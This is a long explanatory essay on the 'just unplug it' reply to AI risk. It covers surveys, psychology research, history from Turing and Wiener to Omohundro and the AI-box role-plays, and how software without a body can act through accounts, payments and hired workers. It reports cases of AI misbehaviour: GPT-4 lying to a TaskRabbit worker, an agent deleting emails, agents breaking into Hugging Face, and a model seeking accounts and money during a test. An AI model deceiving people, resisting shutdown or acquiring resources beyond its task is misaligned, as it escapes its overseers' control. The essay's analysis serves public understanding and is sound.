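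The optimists mostly argued that the situation wouldn't arise. Ten saw no credible way to reach superintelligence soon, and six chains relied on the idea that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people design it and it did not evolve. These are more expert versions of "not yet" and "not capable" from the 2023 comments. Some optimists argued that people would keep control by means other than a switch. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expected that personal AI assistants would block manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

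The leading arguments that Koçak and colleagues describe do not include the claim that people could shut the system down. That claim may still be among the less common arguments, since the study lists 70 mechanisms in total for the two sides. Speakers may also assume it when they make other arguments, since about three-quarters of all the conclusions in the study depended on at least one unstated premise. For example, a guest who says that engineers will fix problems as they appear is probably assuming that they can stop a faulty system while they fix it.

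If well-informed people were calm about AI mainly because it could be shut down, that idea would probably feature more prominently in eight years of long podcast interviews. However, the guests are not a sample of the public, and the host decides much of what they talk about.

### Why the reply may seem more common than it is

The evidence suggests that fewer than 3% of Americans would bring up human control of AI as a reason to reject the extinction warning, and probably fewer than 1% would mention switching it off. Many more would presumably agree that AI could be switched off if somebody suggested it. That share might be about a third, since 35% of Field's experts agreed and 41.5% of Americans think generative AI can only do what people tell it to do. But this is a guess, and the true share could easily be a fifth or a half.

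But people who argue about AI know the reply well. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* devotes a whole page to answering it, and several of the essays already discussed were written to answer it too. It's odd that so many writers respond to it if so few people volunteer it.

One hypothesis is that surveys and conversations bring out different objections. A person filling in a survey writes down the first objection that comes to mind, such as that climate change is more urgent. In a conversation, the other person might reply that the world can worry about two things at once. The sceptic might then say that AI isn't clever enough yet, and hear that it's improving quickly. "Couldn't someone just turn it off?" comes naturally at this point, because the sceptic can ask it without denying that AI could be dangerous.

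Field's choice of nine statements offers some indirect support for this. He took them from the main objections in 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. One of the nine was that AI could be switched off, so the idea does come up when people have time to respond to an argument. However, the interviewees were experts, and one of the arguments was that an advanced system would have a reason to avoid being shut off, which might have prompted them to mention it. The list also doesn't show whether they raised it first or last.

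Writers on AI may mention this objection often even if few people hold it. Someone who gives talks about AI to a few thousand people will hear even a rare objection several times, and may remember it better than a vague remark about other priorities. Writers may also favour objections they know how to answer, and it is easier to answer the claim that a computer can be unplugged than to answer a reader who cares more about climate change.

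Any or all of these could be true. Rethink Priorities recommends interviews and focus groups, in which researchers can ask follow-up questions. An interviewer could answer each objection and see whether people who first mentioned climate change or said "not yet" eventually said that AI could be switched off.

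## Why does switching it off seem like enough?

No survey appears to have asked people why they think AI could simply be switched off. The usual explanations draw on studies of what people picture when they hear "AI" and on psychology experiments unrelated to AI. Six of these explanations assume the belief is a mistake and propose a cause for it. The alternative is that asking "couldn't someone just turn it off?" is sensible, given what most people know about machines, and needs no special explanation.

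### Experience with appliances

Kettles, televisions and vacuum cleaners stop when someone unplugs them. Anyone who has seen this many times will expect the same of a computer, without needing a theory about AI. If the "just unplug it" reply comes from this experience, it should be most common among people who think of AI as a device. It should also weaken when they think of things that carry on without the device in front of them, such as emails that keep arriving while a phone is off, or photographs stored online that survive when the phone is destroyed.

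A little evidence suggests that some people think of AI as a device. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like …", and sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. In one of the two largest groups, with 10% of the answers, people compared AI to a tool such as a calculator, a car engine or a household appliance. But the group also includes hammers and Swiss Army knives, which can't be switched off, and the study didn't ask people what they would do if the tool became dangerous.

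Research on other technology suggests how experience with off switches could mislead people about AI. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. For example, someone who can't connect a phone to a speaker may ask "How does this work?" when they want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Almost everyone can use an off button, and after years of pressing one, people could easily assume they know what it turns off. When someone is using a chatbot on a phone, the button turns off only the phone. Nobody seems to have tested whether people make this mistake with AI.

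### The picture of a single object

If people imagine AI as one thing in one place, switching it off looks like a single action. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked a representative sample of 1,078 adults about AI. Those who had heard of it were asked how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter of the answers (156) mentioned robots, while 42% gave a plausible definition, in which computers do mental work such as learning or making decisions. Cave and colleagues consider robots a less accurate description, because many robots aren't very intelligent and AI doesn't have to act physically. In their summary, they write that 25% "thought it meant robots", which slightly overstates the result, since a person can mention a robot as an example.

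Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). About three in ten said chatbots, and only 8% said robots or science fiction.

| Study | Question | Share for robots | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, Britain, 2019 | How would you describe AI to a friend? | 25% | Computers doing mental work (42%) |
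| Cheng and colleagues, United States, 2023–24 | AI is like … | 8% | A tool or a brain (10% each) |
| Gottfried and colleagues, United States, 2026 | What technology comes to mind first? | 8%, with science fiction | Chatbots (about 30%) |

The countries and the questions differ, so these results don't show that people think of robots less than they used to. The British count also included any answer that mentioned robots, whereas the American researchers were looking for one main idea. Cheng and colleagues found that comparisons with robots became more common during their study.

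About a quarter of the comparisons that Cheng and colleagues collected were with tools, robots or computers, which are all single objects. Only about 4% were with something that grows or has no clear edge, such as a plant, a jungle or the ocean. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since the natural way to complete "AI is like …" is to name one thing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) criticises research on public attitudes in general for treating AI as a single entity, so researchers may have helped to create the picture they report.

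None of the three studies connects how people picture AI to the reply "just unplug it". A chatbot has one name and appears in one window, but people who think of chatbots first may know that the computers are elsewhere. A robot is the clearest example of a single object, but it doesn't fit the reply very well. Someone who imagines a film robot may think that there is only one machine to stop and still doubt that anyone could get near it.

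### A tool that follows its programming

People may also think switching AI off is enough because they see it as a passive tool that does what programmers wrote. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 people who worked with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found recurring disagreements over whether people program AI's abilities or the abilities emerge as developers add computing power, and over whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind.

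The top-down picture fits older "expert systems", whose rules people wrote by hand. It fits today's models badly, because training sets their weights. Many people still seem to hold some version of this picture, judging by the Wisconsin survey.

Seeing AI as a tool explains why some people aren't worried about it, but it doesn't explain as well why they would mention an off switch, since a machine that never misbehaves wouldn't need one. The tool view could still indirectly support "just unplug it", because people don't expect a tool to resist being switched off. Field's AI experts who saw AI as a tool also tended to think it could be switched off, though that doesn't show which belief came first.

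If people say "just unplug it" because they see AI as a tool, that reply may be becoming less common. Cheng and colleagues found that the share of comparisons that made AI seem human rose by 34% over their study, as people more often likened it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant and less often to a computer. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each sentence better than "it". This method counts "AI is a teacher" as humanlike even if the writer meant only that AI explains things, so the rise may exaggerate how far people have stopped seeing AI as a tool.

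### Overestimated understanding

Most people would probably say they understand how a refrigerator works, but many would struggle to give the steps. Waytz (2017) uses this example in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* to introduce a finding by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil that people tend to think they can explain things in more detail than they can. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002.

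*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

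Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, report that adults judge their knowledge of procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of mechanisms. Pulling out a plug is a procedure, and people who say they could do it are right. If they overestimate what they know, they do so about the mechanism: where the system runs, what else depends on those computers, and whether another copy will take over. In that case, asking them to explain step by step how somebody would stop a particular AI system should make them less sure that it would be easy.

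Even if they did, the cause might be more general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding an unrelated one. Someone who had just failed to explain how a zip works might therefore become less confident about switching off AI, without noticing any particular problem with that plan.

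Newer evidence suggests that people overestimate what they know about AI. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, by researchers led by a Rutgers University team, reports an online survey of 5,154 American adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. On average they got 48% right, although 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Daily users of AI scored 49% on average, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

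In each pair, one figure is the proportion of people who feel they understand and the other is the proportion of answers that were correct, so the difference between them doesn't measure overconfidence. Comparing daily users with the whole sample is more informative. Daily users were 23 points more likely to claim a basic understanding but scored only one point higher. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that using AI seems to increase confidence considerably faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be more willing to use it. The participants were volunteers, though the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population.

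A low score on such a test doesn't necessarily mean someone is wrong about the off switch. A person could misjudge most statements about AI and still know that computers need electricity. The answers can also go out of date. In an older quiz described in *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, 79% of respondents were marked wrong for agreeing that AI can write basic software programs by itself, which it now does routinely.

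A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) came closer to connecting knowledge with opinions about danger. People who did well on a knowledge test were more willing to accept that advanced AI is risky, while those who claimed a lot of experience or expertise had views similar to those of low scorers. This is consistent with the idea that people who overestimate their understanding also underestimate the danger. But the institute campaigns on AI risk, and many of those who claimed experience worked in the technology industry, which gives them other reasons to think well of AI.

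### Overestimated control

People may also overestimate how much control they have. In a classic study, *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer described selling one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some chose their ticket and others were given one. When an experimenter later asked what price they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted nearly $9 on average, and the others about $2. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, so Langer concluded that choosing had made people feel they had some influence over the draw.

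Later researchers doubted that people generally overestimate their control. Klusowski, Small and Simmons, in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), ran 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants and found that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it actually improved their chances. Gino, Sharek and Moore, in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control* (2011), found that people overestimate their control when they have little but underestimate it when they have a lot. If that is right, we would need to know how well an off switch works before assuming that people overrate it.

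The limited evidence about AI doesn't suggest that people feel especially powerful. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. In the same survey, 30% thought it likely that AI would enable computers to "become more powerful than us", 16% thought it unlikely, and the rest were in between.

Langer's office workers, however, were judging their own influence, while people who say "just unplug it" usually mean that someone else would do it. A person can feel powerless over AI and still assume that an engineer could switch it off. One British respondent wrote that "people with more brain" would develop it. That is closer to confidence in experts than to an illusion of personal control, and the lottery experiments don't explain it.

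### Threat as bodily force

The last of the six explanations is that people think of danger as something that can hit them. A program without a body would then seem harmless, and one with a body would stop seeming like a threat once it lost power. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports a similar pattern in a 2017 survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. British people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crimes or diagnoses diseases. Cave and colleagues worry that imagining AI with a body could lead the public to focus on armed robots and overlook unfair decisions by software.

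But a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, so people can fear it more without being confused about software. Other evidence also counts against this explanation. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, mention an earlier study of theirs in which lay people, mostly fairly young, considered threats to cyber security both very likely and the least welcome of the developments they rated. The ABC poll also found widespread fear of AI hacking, and hardly anyone in the Rethink Priorities survey mentioned AI's lack of a body. If this explanation was ever important, it probably isn't now, at least for hacking.

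### The reply as a reasonable question

All six explanations assume that people who say "just unplug it" are reasoning badly, which may not be true. Every machine that most people have dealt with stops without power, and Summer Yue stopped her email agent by going to the computer. Expecting that people could stop the next system too is ordinary reasoning from past cases, and it isn't irrational even if it leads to a false conclusion about some future system.

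This account relies on the same facts as the appliance explanation, which attributes the reasoning to habit. Whether the reasoning is a bias depends on whether people would change their minds if the facts were different. The AI experts in Field's survey who trusted the off switch presumably weren't thinking of household appliances.

The reply is often a question rather than a claim, as it was for the survey respondent who didn't "get why" and for the British foreign ministry officials. Someone who warns that an AI system could become dangerous, and then that it could kill everyone, has left out why nobody would stop it in between, and the listener who brings up the off switch has noticed that gap. If an engineer warned that a boiler might explode, people would naturally ask about the safety valve, and nobody would look for a psychological reason for the question.

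It can also be reasonable to rely on a switch without knowing how it works. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) argues that people understand the world much more coarsely than they think, but that they also know how to rely on others who have the details. Passengers trust a pilot to land an aeroplane in fog, though few could explain how it is done. A person who knows nothing about data centres may similarly trust that the people who run them can turn the computers off. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes that scientists' own understanding may not be so different from laypeople's.

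This kind of trust can miss detail. *The People versus Behavioral Science*, a study of what makes people obey rules, found that lay and scientific views largely agreed, but warns that they may agree less when people have to explain how a process works. In its example from physics, people know about force and gravity but make mistakes when they explain what happens to an object during a toss. People who say "just unplug it" could similarly be right that cutting the power stops a computer but wrong about how many computers there are. This evidence also comes from outside AI.

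Psychological explanations appeal to people who already believe the warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience. They support these claims mostly with research on other subjects. All three tendencies might be real, but they would make people resist a false warning as much as a true one. A sceptic could equally say that people fear AI because frightening films come easily to mind, and neither explanation shows whether switching an AI off would work.

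The charitable reading fits people who ask a question, or who say that today's systems can usually be stopped, better than it fits people who are certain that AI will never be dangerous because somebody could pull the plug. No amount of experience with household appliances such as kettles supports that certainty, so it must come partly from something else, whether wishful thinking or not having thought about it for long.

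### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No experiment appears to have isolated the cause of this intuition. A useful one could give everybody the same short story about an AI system that starts to do harm, but randomly vary where the system runs. Some participants would read that it ran on one desktop computer, others that it ran in data centres in several countries, and a third group would not be told. All would rate how easily someone could stop the system and how dangerous it was.

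People who reason from the facts should rate the desktop computer and the data centres very differently, while people who answer from habit should rate them about the same. If the third group's ratings matched those for the desktop, people in that group were probably imagining a single machine without being told to.

Researchers could test the other explanations by changing the story further. It could describe the system as a robot or as software, and give it rules that engineers wrote or abilities that it learned from data. Either the participant or an engineer could control the switch, which would separate overestimated personal control from trust in experts. To test the appliance explanation, researchers could ask some people beforehand about a broken kettle and others about their email account. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) similarly separates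 the idea that a system acts on its own from the idea that it has feelings, although stories about AI tend to combine the two.

A test of the illusion of understanding would need three groups of participants. Before giving their ratings, the first would explain how somebody would stop the system, the second would explain how a zip works, and the third would explain nothing. The second group would be included because of what Meyers and colleagues found. There would be reason to think that people had discovered a gap in their knowledge of AI in particular only if the first group became less confident than the second.

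The researchers would have to ask about the off switch directly, because so few people mention it unprompted. By a rough calculation, they would need about 400 people in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who think the system would be easy to stop, and more than 2,000 to detect a rise from 1% to 2% in the share who mention the switch unprompted.

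## Who has made the argument, and how was it first answered?

The idea of controlling a thinking machine by cutting its power is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, mentioned it on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, though he did not present it as a reason for calm.

### Turing's "strategic moments"

Most of Turing's talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, defends the view that someone could program a computer to behave like a brain. Near the end he addresses people who oppose the idea simply because they dislike it. He says that a machine that thinks might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

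The words "even if" leave open whether cutting the power would work, and Turing never explains how anyone would recognise a strategic moment or what would happen if they missed it. In his view, cutting the power might keep people in charge, but they would still have to live with being less intelligent than their machines. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which nobody worries about because they have lived beside us for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

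The remark therefore gives little support to either side today, since Turing doesn't say whether the switch would save people. An earlier passage of the talk bears more directly on whether people can stay in control. Ada Lovelace, who wrote about a planned mechanical computer in the 1840s, had said that it could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a computer follows its orders, but he denied that people must know where those orders will lead, just as someone who plants a seed gets a plant without understanding how seeds germinate. So he could have agreed with the four in ten Americans who told the Wisconsin researchers that AI can only do what humans tell it to do, without finding that reassuring.

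Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), another radio talk from about the same time. He expected machines to take control at some stage, as feared in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a country destroyed its machines to prevent this.

### Wiener's answer in 1960

The first careful answer to the unplug reply came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, starts from a belief he attributes to "the man in the street", that a machine can produce only what people put into it and so always remains subject to its makers, who can interfere with it whenever they like. Wiener thought people should reject this belief completely. He cites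 no survey, so it is hard to know how many people held it in 1960.

Wiener accepts that the off switch works. People can probably understand anything a machine does eventually, he says, but they may understand it long after the machine has finished. By the time a driver sees the danger and brakes, the car may already have hit the wall. To prevent a disaster, people need a way to change the machine's course, and they need to learn early enough that it needs changing. Wiener compares an operator who lacks this information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because no signals reach the brain about the position of the legs. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he concludes. This is an objection to the first premise of "just unplug it", that someone will notice the danger in time.

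His draughts example supports this less well than some of his others. He reports that draughts programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and says that the programs had escaped their makers' complete control. That overstates what happened. The programmers could no longer predict how the programs would play, but they could still have turned off the computer between moves.

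The example of a bottle factory is better. The owner programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing happens too fast for a person. The owner could have closed the factory on any afternoon, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener's point therefore doesn't depend on machines being quicker than people, although he mostly emphasizes speed.

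He also considered a machine that decides when to launch missiles. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because humanity would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might satisfy those rules and destroy the country. Switching it off after the launch would be useless, which is an objection to the sixth premise, that stopping a system also stops the harm.

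Wiener limited his warning to machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people can't gather the facts and step in before it is complete. In that case, he concluded, people had better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. The warning clearly applies to Perez's example of an agent that rapidly sells off its owner's investments. It doesn't apply to slow machines whose mistakes people can reverse, which still include a good deal of software. Summer Yue's email agent is somewhere in between, since she could stop it but couldn't undo the deletions.

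### The off switch in fiction

By 1970, novelists and film-makers had told stories in which people succeed in switching off a computer and stories in which they fail. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers on 96 billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now. A man leaps for the switch to turn it off, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

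Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) is the famous case in which disconnection works. HAL, the computer that runs a spacecraft, attacks the crew, and the surviving astronaut enters its memory room and pulls out its modules one at a time until it stops. The conditions all favour him, because he knows that HAL is dangerous, there is only one HAL on board, and he can reach it. Even so, he disconnects HAL only after it has killed the other four members of the crew.

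In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film of D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, people can't disconnect the computer because they designed it so that no enemy could disable it. The United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain with its own power supply. Colossus then joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to launch missiles if anyone disobeys. The plot is far-fetched, but the design decision is realistic, because a system built to survive an attack is also harder for its owners to stop.

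These stories are not evidence about real computers, and nobody seems to have measured whether they changed what people think about off switches. There are only anecdotes about films and fear in general. Helen Greiner, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, told one in the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018). When her company first asked focus groups about a robot vacuum, people imagined something like the Terminator pushing a vacuum cleaner and didn't want it in the house. They relaxed once they saw a small disc that they could "give a whack" if it misbehaved. She thought people had stopped fearing computers like HAL in much the same way, once they had computers of their own that kept crashing. Her account fits the idea that people judge AI by the machines they know, but it comes from someone whose business was selling the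 robot.

### How writers on AI risk took it up

Researchers who worried about advanced AI began to address the off switch directly in the early 2000s. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, tested a related proposal, keeping a dangerous AI sealed in a "box", by playing the AI in typed conversations and trying to persuade a volunteer to let him out. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that systems with goals would generally have a reason to avoid being switched off. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, devoted much of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to methods of control, and a year later he asked a TED audience where the off switch for the internet was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with colleagues on "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), a mathematical model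 of when a robot would let a person turn it off.

These writers went beyond Wiener's argument about timing. Wiener's bottle factory does nothing to keep its owner from closing it, and he fails only because he learns too late. From Omohundro onwards, much of the discussion is about a machine that might itself interfere with attempts to stop it. This stronger claim needs more evidence, and someone who rejects it can still accept everything Wiener said in 1960.

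### Obama and the power cord

In 2016 *Wired* interviewed President Barack Obama together with Joi Ito, who ran a technology laboratory at MIT. Ito said that AI able to do everything would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", ready to pull it out as soon as they saw the danger. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reprinted the part of the interview about advanced AI.

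The transcript marks a laugh in the middle of the remark, so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered policy. The remark also depends on what Ito had just said. Somebody standing by the power cord has plenty of warning if the breakthroughs arrive one at a time and everyone can see them coming, but Wiener objected that the warning may not come.

Earlier in the same conversation, Obama gave a more serious answer, mainly about misuse. He said he would tell his national security team not to worry too much yet about machines taking over the world, but to worry about hostile governments or groups using AI to break into systems. One of his examples was a program whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. Being able to pull a plug in the White House would not help much against such a program, because it would be running on a computer in somebody else's building.

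### Tyson changes his mind

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who hosts the museum's annual debate, publicly gave the unplug reply and later took it back. At the end of the 2018 debate, he told the audience he had claimed not to fear AI because he could "just unplug it" or shoot it if it became unruly.

Then Tyson heard a podcast in which the American writer Sam Harris mentioned this comment to a guest who knew about AI. Tyson had forgotten the guest's name, but it was probably Yudkowsky, whose conversation with Harris appears in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. As Tyson told it, the guest said that if you keep a powerful AI in a box, "it gets out of the box every time." Tyson worked out for himself that this was because an AI much cleverer than he was would understand what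 he wanted and could find an argument that convinced him to let it out. He compared himself to a chimpanzee that has resolved not to enter a suspicious room but goes in after someone throws in a banana, because it never imagined that anyone would do that.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had lost two of his five role-plays, so "every time" is too strong. He has never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the volunteers who gave in. A game between two people is also weak evidence of what a machine could do. The argument still weakens one premise of "just unplug it", that the person able to stop a system will choose to. Tyson had imagined himself with his hand on the plug, and he worried afterwards that somebody might talk him out of pulling it.

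Tyson ended the evening with a joke about everyone dying, so his audience might have wondered how serious he was. He sounded more serious eight years later, in a discussion on 17 March 2026 that is included in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026). He called AI that surpasses all human intelligence "lethal" and said that countries should agree by treaty not to build it. He didn't mention unplugging AI, and argued instead from the Cold War, in which fear of mutual destruction had brought both sides to negotiate.

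A member of the 2018 audience raised a different difficulty, asking whether it would be murder to unplug a sentient machine that had tried to kill you. Max Tegmark, a physicist on the panel, pointed out that the police may use deadly force against a human attacker. His answer covers self-defence but not switching off a possibly sentient machine as a precaution.

### Schmidt and the hand on the plug

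Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is often quoted on unplugging AI. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reports his view that once AI systems can improve themselves, safety will require somebody who is ready and able to shut them down. Schmidt was treating the off switch as a precaution against a real danger, whereas people who say "just unplug it" usually mean that there is little or no danger.

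In the television interview, Schmidt described the route to that point as "a series of decisions", in which people first build agents, then give them more powerful goals, and finally tell a computer to learn and do everything. The interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, suggested that such a system might be able to counter an attempt to unplug it. According to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*, Schmidt answered that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", which repeats the proposal without answering the objection. His description also suggests another problem, because if AI becomes dangerous through many small decisions, each one may look too minor to justify a shutdown.

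Schmidt had also drawn the line at self-improvement in an earlier talk at Harvard. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* quotes him as saying that "as long as the system isn't busy learning on its own, you're okay". At the museum in 2026 he still called self-improvement the point at which humanity must decide what to allow, but he put more weight on regulation and on having AI systems control other AI systems. He thought that even a superintelligence, an AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined, could be "contained".

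### Researchers who expect people to stay in control

Sceptics more often doubt that dangerous AI is coming at all than share Schmidt's confidence that it can be controlled. On the 2018 panel, John Giannandrea, who then led Google's work on AI, saw no sign that general AI was about to arrive. He said that children learn from a few examples while computers needed hundreds of thousands, and that Google's champion Go program couldn't play noughts and crosses unless someone programmed it to. Ruchir Puri of IBM said that a computer needed about 750 pictures to recognise a cat, and that machines were so far from general intelligence that he found the question almost funny. Greiner told the audience not to worry about general AI "yet", but she did worry about people hacking AI systems or using them maliciously.

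These were reasonable descriptions of the technology in 2018, but they supported only the claim that AI was not a threat yet. An ordinary chatbot can now play noughts and crosses, discuss Go and identify a cat without anyone programming it for each task, so a person who was calm in 2018 because AI was so limited needs a different reason today.

Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University and one of the sceptics at the 2026 debate, said that a language model is a mathematical equation that turns a question into an answer and has no mind. She found it hard to see how that could become so dangerous, at least in the short term. But a model connected to a bank account can move money whether or not it has a mind. Rush also didn't think that training larger models would be enough to make them pursue goals of their own, because they would need other software to let them remember things and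 act. That is true of today's agents, but developers already supply such software, so it may not be much of a barrier.

Schmidt argued that companies find mistakes and fix them fairly quickly, though he conceded that these systems develop new abilities that nobody knows how to test for, and that a released model will do something wrong at some point. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agreed that nobody can test for everything in advance. He thought finding problems after release was fine while the systems were much less intelligent than people, but not if companies kept making them smarter.

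This is close to Wiener's disagreement with the man in the street. Fixing faults afterwards works if people can still respond after the first serious one, and Schmidt and Soares differ mainly about whether they will be able to. People have repaired nearly all the faulty software of past decades, which supports Schmidt's view. But Soares fears a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, so past repairs can't settle the disagreement.

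Soares also described how the objections he hears have changed. People used to tell him that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, and later that nobody would be stupid enough to train AI to run by itself. (The museum's transcript gives these lines to Schmidt, but they are plainly Soares's.) Companies have since done both with their most capable models. Like "just unplug it", those objections assumed that people would take an obvious precaution, but in both cases companies found it more useful not to.

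### Back in the mass media

The unplug reply returned to the general press in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and legislators took up bills about off switches. *The New Yorker* published a cover showing a man who cannot pull a plug, a joke that works best on readers who expect pulling it to be easy. Kim Komando, an American broadcaster who explains consumer technology to a general audience, discussed unplugging AI in her column. Turing had raised the idea 75 years earlier, as an aside in a talk on the BBC's most highbrow radio station.

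## How could software with no body do harm?

An AI agent can affect the world without a body because the software around it can pass its requests to a website, a bank, a machine or a person to carry out. The two people in the Rethink Priorities survey who objected that AI has no body were right about the model alone, since text by itself doesn't move anything.

People who work from home can pay a supplier, cancel a delivery, hire a plumber and lock a colleague out of the office computer system without leaving their desks. Nobody at the other end sees them do it. Anyone who stole their passwords could do the same, and so could an AI agent that had them.

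### Networks, accounts and money

Software can do harm most directly over a computer network. An AI agent writes a command, and the software around it runs the command, which sends a request to another computer. That computer checks whether the request has the right form and, usually, whether it comes with a valid password. It generally can't detect whether a person typed the request. If the request passes these checks, or a software flaw lets it through, the computer may send files, change or delete them, or run a program.

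AI can do harm without being hostile. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes between people hacking AI systems, people using AI to hack other systems, and AI hacking systems by itself, "not even maliciously". He thinks the last could be the most destabilising.

An agent can do more with accounts, because a website treats whoever has the password as the account's owner. With access to someone's email, an agent can write to colleagues in that person's name and often reset the passwords to other accounts. The owner may have given it access on purpose, as Summer Yue did. An agent can also open its own accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the company's model Claude needed an email address, and needed a phone number to get one. It tried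 several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider that didn't require one.

Software can get people to do physical work by paying them. A payment is only a message telling a bank's computer to change two balances, but it can lead a supplier to load a lorry or a cloud company to switch on more computers. An agent with access to a payment account can therefore cause physical events in places it has no other connection to. Banks check identities, limit payments and sometimes reverse them, so this channel is better guarded than most. Claude's failure to pay for a phone number is weak evidence that these safeguards work.

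### People who act on messages

An agent could also hire a person to do physical tasks. It could advertise a small job on a website, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building, and pay the worker through the same site. The worker may never learn who wrote the advertisement. Criminals already use this method to recruit "money mules", who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, sometimes believing they have an ordinary job.

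When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, it described a test in which the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had poor eyesight. Researchers operated the website for the model, so the test shows that a worker can be fooled, but not that the model could have arranged the job alone. Hiring people is risky for anyone with something to hide, because each worker can ask questions, refuse a strange request or call the police.

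Software can persuade people without paying them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

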